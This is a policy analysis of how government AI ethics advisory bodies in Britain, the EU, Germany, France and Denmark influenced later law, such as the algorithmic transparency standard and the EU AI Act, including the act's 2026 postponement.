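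The 2025 target fell short of a complete register because it covered only the tools that departments had themselves identified and left out their associated public bodies. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, noted some improvement in Britain but said that many high-risk systems identified by civil society groups were still missing.

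The total also gives equal weight to very different tools. The register includes the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer and RentSense, which Camden Council uses to identify tenants falling behind with their rent. The RentSense record is far more useful to someone who wants to question how a public body treats individuals. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service planned to assess whether the records were achieving their original purpose, which the number of records does not measure.

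The requirement also rests on policy rather than legislation, so a future government could withdraw it without asking Parliament. When asked in 2023 about the case for a statutory duty, the Cabinet Office replied that the standard was still maturing, as Parallel Parliament records. The Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) argued for a statutory footing soon after ministers announced the mandate. In a December 2024 Lords debate on a bill about algorithmic decisions by public authorities, a minister expressed confidence in the policy mandate.

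### The two reviews and later law

The mandate achieves part of what was recommended in the bias review. It covers central government, but not the councils and police forces whose use of algorithms the centre had studied. In 2021 the government consulted on transparency reporting for public sector algorithms as part of its data protection reforms. The law that eventually followed, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, contains no general duty to publish transparency records. It also relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as the right to human intervention.

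The review covered reducing bias as well as disclosing algorithms, and recommended guidance on how equality law applies to algorithms. DSIT has since pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, in which it worked with the data protection and equality regulators to support new ways of reducing bias in AI systems. The challenge may have produced better methods, but it did not require anyone to use them.

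The online targeting review of February 2020 is closer to later law, but its influence is harder to establish. The centre wanted a regulator to oversee the systems that decide what people see online. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to consider their algorithms when they assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content or that children will encounter harmful content, and Ofcom enforces these duties. Ministers accepted in 2021 that Ofcom's codes should deal with whole systems, which is direct evidence that they had considered the centre's advice. But they had proposed an online harms regulator in a white paper in April 2019, ten months before the review.

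Other recommendations were less successful. The centre wanted platforms to keep public archives of political advertisements and some others, including those for jobs and housing, but the 2023 Act does not require this. It also wanted the regulator to have the power to make platforms give independent researchers access to their data. The Act only required Ofcom to report on the subject. Two years later, Parliament gave ministers a power to create such access, but researchers and campaigners had been asking for it for years by then, so the centre can claim at most part of the credit.

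### The assurance programme

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government promised a roadmap for the AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems can be trusted. The centre published the roadmap that December, and one of the roadmap's aims was an accountable assurance profession. A collection of assurance techniques followed in June 2023. In early 2024 the centre, by then renamed, published an introduction to AI assurance.

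DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* revived the idea of an AI assurance profession in September 2025, after the centre's assurance staff had moved to another part of the department. The government promised to convene a consortium to work towards it. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, also lists a skills framework, work on assurers' access to information and an innovation fund among the planned actions.

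The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium began work in June 2026, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional institute for IT, leads it, and the other members include the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. In its first year the consortium is to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It will also map the information assurers need from the companies they assess, since they can check very little without access to a system's data or design. BCS's *AI assurance* names a professional register as a likely way for practitioners to show that they follow the code.

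The policy has been unusually consistent, but the AI assurance profession is still at an early stage. More than four years after the centre's roadmap, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) described a field of over 12,000 workers with no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Growth estimates vary widely. Government analysis suggests the market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed, while a techUK director quoted in the launch announcement spoke of sixfold growth over a decade.

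The consortium has an initial term of one year. Within weeks of its launch, a new prime minister announced the abolition of its sponsor department. Claire Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, wrote that the institute was waiting for official confirmation of where the consortium would sit.

### How much credit the centre deserves

The transparency standard is the strongest case of the centre's lasting influence, because the government referred to the centre's review when it launched the standard and the centre's staff helped to design it. *Designing transparency for government AI* records that Estonia's government translated the standard and tried it out.

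Others also asked for transparency. MPs had called for a list of government algorithms while ministers were still setting the centre up, according to UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs' call for algorithm list*. The Committee on Standards in Public Life made its own recommendation in early 2020, months before the bias review, and DSIT later presented the standard as "directly addressing" that recommendation. A House of Lords committee, quoted in the Public Law Project's letter, found it "virtually impossible to find out where and how" departments were using AI and called for participation to be mandatory. When officials confirmed that they would name tools used for purposes such as detecting sham marriages, a report shared by Patient Safety Learning called this a victory for campaigners.

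The centre therefore deserves substantial credit for the form of the standard and a smaller share for the decision to make it compulsory. It deserves less for the Online Safety Act, which ministers were already planning. It did much of the early work on assurance, but the government had set that task in its own strategy.

The timing gives some support to those who wanted the centre closer to government. The centre still had a strong outside board and the promise of a statute when it made its recommendation on transparency, but ministers did not act on the mandatory part for more than three years. By February 2024 the board had gone and the staff belonged to the department that announced the requirement. Hess-Rheingans said that the announcement had secured ministerial backing across departments, which a report from an outside adviser could not have done alone.

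But working inside government was not enough to fill the register. The centre's staff had promoted the standard from within since 2021, yet the register held only seven records by March 2024. The number rose only after the mandate, and after the National Audit Office, the press and campaigners had drawn attention to the lack of records and Kyle had publicly admitted the failure. These critics were free to embarrass a minister, and an independent centre might have been too.

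## The EU expert group and the German Data Ethics Commission

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Germany's Data Ethics Commission both disbanded years before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. But the EU turned most of the expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI into binding duties in the Act, and lawmakers named the group in the text. The German commission's five levels of risk resemble the Act's risk levels, but there is much less evidence that lawmakers took the idea from Germany. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that draw most on the expert group's work, so companies do not have to comply with them yet.

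### Who sat on the expert group

The European Commission chose the expert group's 52 members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The Commission had asked for a balance of gender, age and geographic origin, and the members came from 28 countries. In slides for a seminar at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Google, IBM, Bosch, BMW and Santander had seats, and only four members were philosophers.

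In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included trade associations. They noted that the software company SAP had three links to the group, through an employee, a trade association and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told them that the group lacked an academic expert on data protection.

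Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group at the European Commission, defended its mixed membership in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), writing in her own name. She argued that it made sense to involve companies because the guidelines would be voluntary and companies would have to put them into practice. But the same members were also to advise on regulation, in which many of their employers had a direct financial interest. The group's register entry on EU Monitor lists helping to prepare legislation among its tasks.

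Outsiders could not check how the European Commission dealt with such conflicts. It refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, according to Journalist Support's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The problem extended beyond the companies, since the digital rights organisation Access Now, which also had a seat, received some funding from technology firms.

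### Seven requirements, adopted by consensus

The group had nine months to write its ethics guidelines and met nine times in person. Under its rules, it adopted documents by consensus and voted only if consensus was impossible. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, although the group stated on the first page of the guidelines that members did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

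In December 2018 the group published a draft with ten requirements for AI systems, and more than 500 people and organisations commented on it. For the final version of 8 April 2019, the members combined eight of the ten into four pairs, kept transparency and accountability, and added a new requirement on society and the environment. The result was a list of seven:

- human agency and oversight, including protection of fundamental rights;
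- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, resistance to attack and a fallback plan;
- privacy and data governance, including the quality of data and access to it;
- transparency, including the ability to trace and explain what a system does;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including accessibility and the involvement of stakeholders;
- societal and environmental wellbeing, including effects on democracy;
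- accountability, including audits and redress.

The members derived these requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They also wrote a list of questions that developers could use to check a system against each requirement.

Commenters had complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, which might suggest that a company could make ethical promises instead of meeting its legal duties. The group set up a small legal task force to remove this impression. The final version lists lawfulness, ethics and robustness as separate requirements for trustworthy AI.

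The European Commission endorsed the seven requirements in a communication, a formal statement of policy, on the day the group published them. According to Smuha, the Commission had around 700 active expert groups and rarely devoted a communication to the work of one. The group therefore had some influence on official policy within its first year, though that policy still encouraged companies to meet the requirements rather than obliging them to.

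### Red lines and ethics washing

The most serious dispute concerned "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should be allowed to develop or deploy. The group initially asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define some. Klöver and Fanta reported that the two held several workshops and named the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, AI systems that conceal what they are, and research on autonomous weapons.

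The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included all four subjects, but as "critical concerns", and the members said they had not agreed on how serious these were. The wording was often mild. For citizen scoring in a limited field, such as schools or driving licences, the members asked for a transparent procedure and ideally a way to opt out.

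By April the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" had gone. Metzinger blamed the industry members. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the group removed "red lines". Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

Academics, as well as industry, pressed for deletions. The draft had a section on longer-term risks, including artificial consciousness and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. According to Klöver and Fanta, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The members reduced it to a footnote, in which they recorded that some of them took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Smuha confirmed that the group argued about this until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption,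 and that members often did not split into companies and everyone else on the most controversial points.

Metzinger called the outcome ethics washing, which he defined in his parliamentary slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He repeated the charge in a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, calling the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and saying that talk of trustworthy AI served to decorate an investment strategy. He also objected to the term "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can deserve trust and that an unscrupulous government can do more harm with a reliable machine. He had nevertheless signed the guidelines and considered them the best in the world on the subject.

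Floridi (2019) described the guidelines as a benchmark for ethically good AI in the EU, but warned that unethical practices could undermine the move from principles to practice. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* welcomed the grounding of the principles in human rights, which it expected to make later legislation easier. It criticised the number of business members and asked the European Commission to set red lines itself. Smuha made the fullest defence, arguing that critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had told the group to write non-binding guidelines. She also pointed out that existing EU law still applied to AI and that nobody had declared a halt to new laws.

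Smuha also argued that the consensus rule prevented any one interest from imposing its views. It did, but it also put determined opponents in a strong position to block proposals. An absolute ban was an obvious target because it leaves little room for compromise in the wording.

Metzinger's account of the drafting is more convincing than his complaint that nothing in the guidelines is non-negotiable. In the final text, the members wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found. But they did not say which uses would fail it, and a company would apply the test to its own product.

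Some evidence supports the charge of delay. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The interruption was short, however, and the group published its advice on regulation in June 2019.

### Advice on regulation

On 26 June 2019 the group presented its policy and investment recommendations. The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives the total as 33. ALLAI is an organisation founded by three of the group's members, and its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* gives the total as more than 100, presumably because it includes the individual proposals under each heading.

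In this document the group went beyond voluntary ethics and asked the EU to ban the mass scoring of individuals, discuss and define red lines, and base new regulation on risk. It also said that governments should refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance and that AI systems should have to disclose that they are not human, as Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* reported. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, the group wanted the EU to consider mandatory traceability, audits and oversight before use.

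These proposals count against the view that the group as a whole was a way to avoid regulation. The Wired-Gov commentary *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* criticised the call for new rules as premature and at odds with the idea of a flexible, voluntary toolkit. It also quoted the group's warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation", so the members had not settled all their differences.

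Other critics thought the recommendations were still too favourable to industry. Access Now praised the proposed ban on scoring in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, but said the overriding aim was to spread AI as quickly as possible. The legal scholar Veale (2020) argued that the group had neglected the power that comes from controlling the digital economy's infrastructure, in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*.

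The European Commission then extended the group's mandate for a year so it could test its list of questions. The members had wanted to try the list on several real cases before publishing the guidelines but ran out of time. From June to December 2019, organisations could give feedback through an online survey, interviews and the European AI Alliance, a public forum attached to the group. The final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI appeared in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool, along with a paper on how the recommendations might work in healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. The group's mandate then ended.

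Others can keep using the list without the group. The European Commission later said that more than 350 organisations had taken part in the pilot. That shows interest in the test, but it is weak evidence of how many still use the list or have changed a product because of it. Users assess themselves and do not have to show anyone their answers.

Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, were disappointed well before the mandate ended. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI, its main policy document before the draft law. The two wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that officials had prepared the white paper without direct input from the group or waiting for its final results. Members read about it in the press. Their proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics had disappeared,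 and they concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

This account and the European Commission's claim that the white paper drew on the group's recommendations can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because officials can use an adviser's published documents without consulting the adviser again. The white paper referred to the seven requirements and concluded from feedback on them that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. That conclusion helps explain which requirements later became law.

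### Germany's five levels

The German government gave its Data Ethics Commission one year to develop ethical benchmarks and recommendations for protecting individuals, preserving social cohesion and promoting prosperity, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Germany opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020). Ministers supplied a list of questions on algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The justice and interior ministries shared responsibility for the commission, whose members came from technology, ethics, law and various organisations. Two professors, the ethicist Christiane Woopen and the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst, were its joint spokespersons.

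The German Data Ethics Commission published its opinion, with 75 recommendations, on 23 October 2019, according to the University of Cologne's *The Data Ethics Commission presents its Opinion to the German Federal Government*. It roughly met its deadline. Its task was narrower than the European group's, since it did not have to write a guide for companies or run a pilot.

The German Data Ethics Commission considered algorithmic systems in general, of which AI was only one kind. It distinguished decisions that a person makes with the help of an algorithm, decisions that an algorithm largely steers, and decisions that an algorithm makes without human involvement. A system's "criticality" depended on its potential for harm, which regulators would judge by a common set of criteria. IRDT (2021), an institute for digital law in Trier, later presented the scheme as a pyramid. Most systems are at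 the bottom and need no special regulation, while those at the top would face a ban.

| German level | Potential for harm | Proposed treatment | Closest category in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules | Minimal risk, with no specific duties |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, later checks | Duties of disclosure, for example for chatbots |
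| 3 | Regular or significant | Further measures, such as approval before use | High risk, with an assessment before sale |
| 4 | Serious | Further measures, such as a live connection for supervisors | No separate category |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban | Prohibited practices |

The two schemes have a similar structure, but the German proposal was stricter at the middle risk levels. A public authority might have to approve a level 3 system in advance, whereas the AI Act lets companies that develop high-risk systems carry out many of the assessments themselves. The Act also has nothing like the constant supervision that the German proposal suggested for level 4.

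The methods of classification also differ. DataEthics.eu's *German Data Ethics Commission safeguarding digital sovereignty of Europe is ethical responsibility* describes a criteria-based assessment scheme that would apply to any algorithmic system. EU lawmakers instead listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, in an annex, and added products that already need safety checks. A list is easier for companies to apply, but a dangerous use that nobody anticipated stays outside the high-risk rules until the European Commission adds it.

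The German members wanted their work to have effects beyond Germany, and AlgorithmWatch noted this ambition in its headline, *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*. On the day the opinion came out, Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), which turned the opinion into demands on EU legislators. One of the 16 members, Paul Nemitz, was also a senior adviser in the European Commission's justice department, but a different department led the drafting of the AI Act.

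### What became of the seven requirements

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text in 2024. Articles 8 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, and later articles add duties for the companies that develop them and the organisations that use them.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Binding rules for high-risk systems | What the Act leaves out or makes voluntary |
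|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design for human oversight (Article 14); trained overseers at the organisation using the system (Article 26) | A general duty to protect human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data (Article 10) | Privacy, which remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
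| Transparency | Logs (Article 12); instructions for users (Article 13); explanations of certain decisions (Article 86) | Publication of how a system works |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility (Article 16) | Diverse teams and the involvement of stakeholders |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No general duty | Environmental aims in voluntary codes (Article 95) |
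| Accountability | Technical documentation (Article 11); quality management (Article 17); assessment before sale (Article 43) | Compensation for harm |

The requirements on oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability therefore became largely binding. The EU split the requirement on privacy and data governance because it already had a data protection law. It made the data part of the fairness requirement binding, but companies can decide whether to consult the people a system will affect.

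The requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing, which the group had added after its consultation, fared worst. Companies that supply general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document their energy consumption, but developers of high-risk systems have no general duty to limit environmental damage. This is probably partly because lawmakers modelled the Act on product safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that each product meets certain standards. A single product's effect on democracy or the climate is hard to test in this way.

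All seven appear together only in recital 27. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts may use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties of their own. In recital 27, lawmakers describe the seven as non-binding principles that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

The European Parliament had tried to give the expert group's principles more weight. In June 2023 it voted for an article that would have required everyone covered by the AI Act to make their best efforts to follow general principles taken largely from the group's list. The requirement would have applied to all AI systems, whatever their risk. The article was dropped during negotiations with the member states.

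### What became of the red lines

The EU's first prohibitions on AI practices took effect in February 2025. They fully cover one of the four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out and partly cover another.

Article 5 bans social scoring when it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to treatment in a context unrelated to the original behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities. It does not cover every score, so a bank can still rate a borrower's ability to repay a loan. In their 2018 draft, the members had similarly been more worried about general judgements of a person's character than about scores for one purpose.

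Lawmakers banned the police from using facial recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. They also banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Many other forms of remote biometric identification are high-risk uses, which are legal if the developer and the user meet the requirements.

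Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The group had asked for such a rule in June 2019. The Act does not prohibit AI systems that conceal what they are as a category. It also does not cover autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

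The risks that the group had moved to a footnote also returned in another form. The AI Act sets special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and recital 110 lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks. But lawmakers added these rules after the release of ChatGPT, and there is no sign that they took them from the deleted section.

### How strong the evidence of borrowing is

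The seven requirements have an unusually well-documented path from the expert group's guidelines, through the white paper and the proposal, to the final AI Act. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal, the European Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines. Recitals 7 and 27 of the Act cite the guidelines, and Article 95 refers to the EU's ethical guidelines as a source for codes of conduct.

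The European Commission had reason to emphasise this history, since a proposal looks better if 52 experts and hundreds of organisations have already worked on it. It also noted at the time that the requirements were largely consistent with other international principles. The group's members put existing ideas, such as human oversight and transparency, into a list that officials could adapt for a law. The Commission had endorsed that list two years earlier.

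The prohibitions are harder to attribute to the group's advice. In June 2019 the group specifically called for a ban on mass scoring, and the later rule was close to what it asked for. But the European Commission did not propose such a ban in the white paper, and campaigners and members of the European Parliament pressed for one before the 2021 proposal. The group was an early supporter of the ban, but its advice alone did not bring it about.

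The best evidence that EU officials knew about the German commission's proposal is a sentence in the European Commission's white paper citing its call for five levels of risk, from no regulation to a complete ban. The officials did not adopt the proposal at that point, and divided AI only into high-risk applications and the rest. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were among those who criticised this division as too crude. The 2021 draft was closer to the German model, with more categories, including outright bans.

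The German commission may well have contributed to that change, but the Act's recitals do not mention it, and the expert group had recommended risk-based rules four months before the German opinion appeared. The commission deserves some credit for a graded scheme that policymakers could easily picture, but the claim that the EU copied its five levels goes too far.

### The postponement

The EU had planned to apply the rules on most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws. Euronews (2025) listed analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications among the uses affected.

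The final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems sold on their own and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a lack of the technical standards companies needed to comply. The group's robustness requirement had become law, but engineers still needed to know which tests would satisfy it.

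The delay leaves the group's influence on the law largely intact. Lawmakers could have abandoned the approach but kept it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS stressed in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the rules are still based on risk and that most of the changes concern deadlines and the powers of supervisors. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), one amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which may help with the group's fairness requirement.

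Claims that the group changed practice are weaker. Some companies have prepared for the high-risk rules, but as of December 2026 no regulator can enforce them yet. An employer can still use software to reject job applicants without the human oversight that Article 26 will require, although data protection and equality law apply.

The prohibitions, by contrast, are already in force, and the Omnibus added two more. From 2 December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed neither ban as a red line. In 2019 the industry members kept absolute bans out of the guidelines but accepted the seven requirements. As of 2026, companies must obey the bans, but most of the duties based on the requirements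 will not apply for at least another year.

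## National councils in France, Denmark, Singapore and Austria

France and Denmark still have active councils on digital and data ethics. Austria's Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence has stopped work, and it is unclear whether Singapore's advisory council still meets. The French and Danish councils share staff with an older ethics body, while the other two worked with a ministry or agency that also promoted the technology. But the councils that lasted did not always achieve the most. Denmark's clearest legal result came from an expert group that lasted less than a year, and Singapore's regulators have kept building on a framework they published within months of their council's creation.

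### France

In July 2019 French Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Jean-François Delfraissy, the president of the national bioethics committee (CCNE), to set up a pilot committee on the ethics of digital technology. It first met that December. In his letter, extracts of which appear in CCNE's *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024*, Philippe asked the members to write about ethical questions, help inform and train the public, and prepare for a permanent committee. In Britain, by contrast, the creation of the promised permanent body depended on ministers finding time for a bill.

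France's public research organisations had created a joint commission on the ethics of digital research, CERNA, in 2012, and many of its members later joined the pilot committee. In *Pour une éthique du numérique*, edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022), CERNA's former chair, Max Dauchet, recalled that it struggled at first to produce opinions because the subject had a small audience and unclear boundaries. The pilot committee's director, Claude Kirchner, had led one of the two studies that gave rise to CERNA, and he now presides over the permanent committee.

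The pilot was small. Its 26 members were volunteers who met once a month. They had two rooms in the bioethics committee's offices, help from its administrative staff and a share of its budget. From September 2022 they also had one full-time writer on a temporary contract. The British centre, by comparison, had about 33 staff in early 2024.

The pilot produced nine opinions in four and a half years. Philippe had requested the first three subjects: self-driving vehicles, conversational agents such as chatbots, and AI in medical diagnosis. The members addressed all three, but did not adopt the opinion on diagnosis until November 2022, more than three years after his letter. Others could also refer questions. The computer science institute Inria asked whether researchers who change their name should be able to change it on papers they had already published. The members replied that nobody could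 guarantee a complete or invisible change, and suggested neutral digital identifiers that would display an author's current name while archives kept the original document.

The opinion on conversational agents appeared at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It dealt with the risk that people would attribute human qualities to a machine, and with "deadbots", which imitate someone who has died. Germain and colleagues, all members of the pilot committee and so judging their own work, thought it was probably the first committee to analyse the ethics of chatbots. The early date gives their claim some support. Blair and Hague complained that British advisers had overlooked language models until ChatGPT made headlines, a criticism that would be harder to make of the French committee.

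The opinion had limited effect on the law. The members recommended that people should know when they are talking to a machine, and the EU's AI Act now requires companies to design chatbots to make this clear. But the European Commission had already proposed that rule in April 2021, months before the opinion.

After ChatGPT's release, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked the pilot committee for a further opinion on generative AI. The members delivered it on 30 June 2023 with 22 recommendations, two of which resemble provisions of the AI Act. One was a legal obligation to watermark generated content so that people could tell it from human work. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to mark such content in a form that software can detect. This is close to what the members asked for, but the idea was already in the negotiations, because the European Parliament had voted two weeks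 before the opinion to make companies disclose AI-generated content.

The members also leaned towards treating generative systems and the large models behind them as high-risk once companies put them on the market. Less than five months after receiving the opinion, the French government argued for nearly the opposite. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in calling for codes of conduct for these models instead of the binding rules that the European Parliament wanted. The final Act contains separate duties for general-purpose models and does not class them all as high-risk.

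Timing also weakened the opinion that the pilot's members wrote on their own initiative about facial recognition and the analysis of posture and behaviour. CCNE suggests it may have helped people assess security measures planned for the 2024 Paris Olympics. But the members adopted it in November 2023, six months after the French parliament had passed a law that authorised trials of software to detect unusual events in camera footage but excluded facial recognition.

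#### The long handover

Philippe had expected the pilot to end after 18 months, around mid-2021, but it continued until May 2024, partly because of the pandemic. In a February 2022 book, the pilot's members said an independent successor was urgently needed, but the government took more than two years to issue the decree.

The appointments took longer still. According to the new committee (CCNEN, 2025), Kirchner became president in February 2025, but the other members had not yet been appointed. When France hosted an international AI summit in Paris earlier that month, the committee had no president or members. Delfraissy had warned in the bioethics committee's activity report that the new committee was far behind schedule and that setting it up had become an emergency. The former members kept some work going in the meantime. A joint working group on brain–machine interfaces started in June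 2024, and the former members helped organise a conference in Paris that November.

The appointment method makes it hard for any one minister to control the committee. The president of the republic appoints its president. According to the *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2025), seven ministers each proposed one member, research institutions proposed six more, and the others came from bodies such as the data protection authority and the national ombudsman. France's highest administrative court and highest ordinary court each chose their own member. Members are unpaid, as the pilot's members were, and serve three-year terms that can be renewed once. At least six of the twenty had worked on the pilot, so the government preserved much of the pilot's experience despite the delay.

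CCNE describes the decree as the basis for a lasting structure, but also gives the digital committee's term as five years, which would end in May 2029. French rules generally limit advisory committees created by decree to five years at a time, but exempt those that exist under an act of parliament, such as the bioethics committee. The digital committee therefore needs periodic renewal, and a future government could end it by letting the decree expire.

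#### Borrowing the bioethics committee's route to parliament

The bioethics committee also handles the new committee's administration and finances. This saves money and gives the new committee an established address, but makes its practical independence depend partly on the bioethics committee's budget.

The connection has another advantage. In the activity report, Delfraissy said the bioethics committee's opinions have influence largely because they feed into national debates and inform members of parliament before a vote. France revises its bioethics law periodically, and since 2011 the committee has had to organise public debates before each revision. Digital policy has no comparable cycle, so an opinion on chatbots or facial recognition may appear when parliament has no decision to make on the subject or has already made one.

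In April 2026 CCNE and CCNEN made recommendations on neurotechnologies, which measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. They recommended banning invasive devices outside medicine and wanted the law to treat brain data as sensitive personal data. They also asked for that year's bioethics debates to include the subject and for the government to consider it when revising the law.

The first part of this request succeeded in general terms. According to CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*, the debates had 330 events with about 20,000 participants, and the bioethics committee's resulting opinion covers neuroscience and AI, among other subjects. But this is weak evidence of the digital committee's influence, because the bioethics committee had helped write the request, was running the debates, and had named neuroscience as a likely subject more than a year earlier. The stronger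 test will be whether the next bioethics law restricts invasive devices or protects brain data.

The digital committee was active throughout 2026. Its work included the April opinion, and a statement by CCNE (2026) on young people and social networks presents the two committees side by side. The Council on AI and Digital Technology (CIANum), which began work in 2025 as the successor to an older digital council, has a similar remit. It advises the government on AI, issues its own opinions and helps define French positions abroad. The digital committee has a narrower subject and formal links to the courts and research institutions, but a minister who wants quick advice on AI policy can now ask CIANum instead.

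### Denmark

Denmark's government began by appointing a temporary expert group in March 2018, led by Allan Søgaard Larsen, a former chief executive of the emergency services company Falck. In November the group published nine recommendations, including a national data ethics council, a label for companies that handle data responsibly, and a requirement for large companies to cover data ethics in their annual reports.

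All three proposals led to action. The government launched the Data Ethics Council in 2019, and business and consumer organisations introduced a label, the D-seal, in 2021. The reporting requirement is the clearest case of influence because it became law. In May 2020 the Danish parliament added section 99 d to the Financial Statements Act, and companies had to apply it to financial years beginning in 2021 or later. A new government had taken office in June 2019, so the proposal had support beyond the ministers who commissioned it.

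The law applied to listed companies and to others above certain thresholds for assets, turnover and staff. A company had to describe its data ethics policy and how it worked with the issues, or explain why it had no policy. Because this approach, known as "comply or explain", did not make a policy mandatory and the act did not define ethical data use, the law was easy to introduce and to satisfy. A bank could meet the requirement by describing how it decides which customer data to feed into a credit model, or by publishing a page of general promises.

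The law is good evidence of the group's influence, since it came only 18 months after such a specific recommendation. It is harder to show whether companies changed how they use data, since their annual reports describe their policies in their own words.

Denmark's standing council has had a broader and less defined job. The OECD's *Danish Data Ethics Council* (2025) lists the council's first tasks as defining data ethics, examining how public authorities combine data from different sources, and raising awareness of ethical dilemmas. These tasks suit a body meant to support public debate over many years, but none would lead directly to a bill.

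Denmark's data ethics council gets its daily support from Nationalt Center for Etik (2026), a public body that also serves the Danish Council on Ethics, which deals with biomedicine, and the committees that review medical research. The centre describes all the bodies it serves as independent. As in France, the newer council can draw on people who already know how to run an ethics committee, and the centre would still have work to do if the government lost interest in data ethics. The council's mandate is less secure than its staff support, because the government created the council by its own decision and could change its task in the same way.

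The Danish government left the country's data ethics council off the consultation list for a bill on developing and using AI in elderly care, a subject that involves sensitive data about people who may find it difficult to object. The council submitted comments on the bill in December 2025 and noted the omission at the start of its response (Dataetisk Råd, 2025).

The omission may have been an oversight, and Danish consultations are open enough that the council could still respond. But the council's role is to advise the government and parliament on this kind of question, and only months earlier the government had declined its request for an ethical assessment of the police intelligence bill. Nobody has to consult the council or reply to it, so it relies on noticing bills in time and on members of parliament's willingness to listen.

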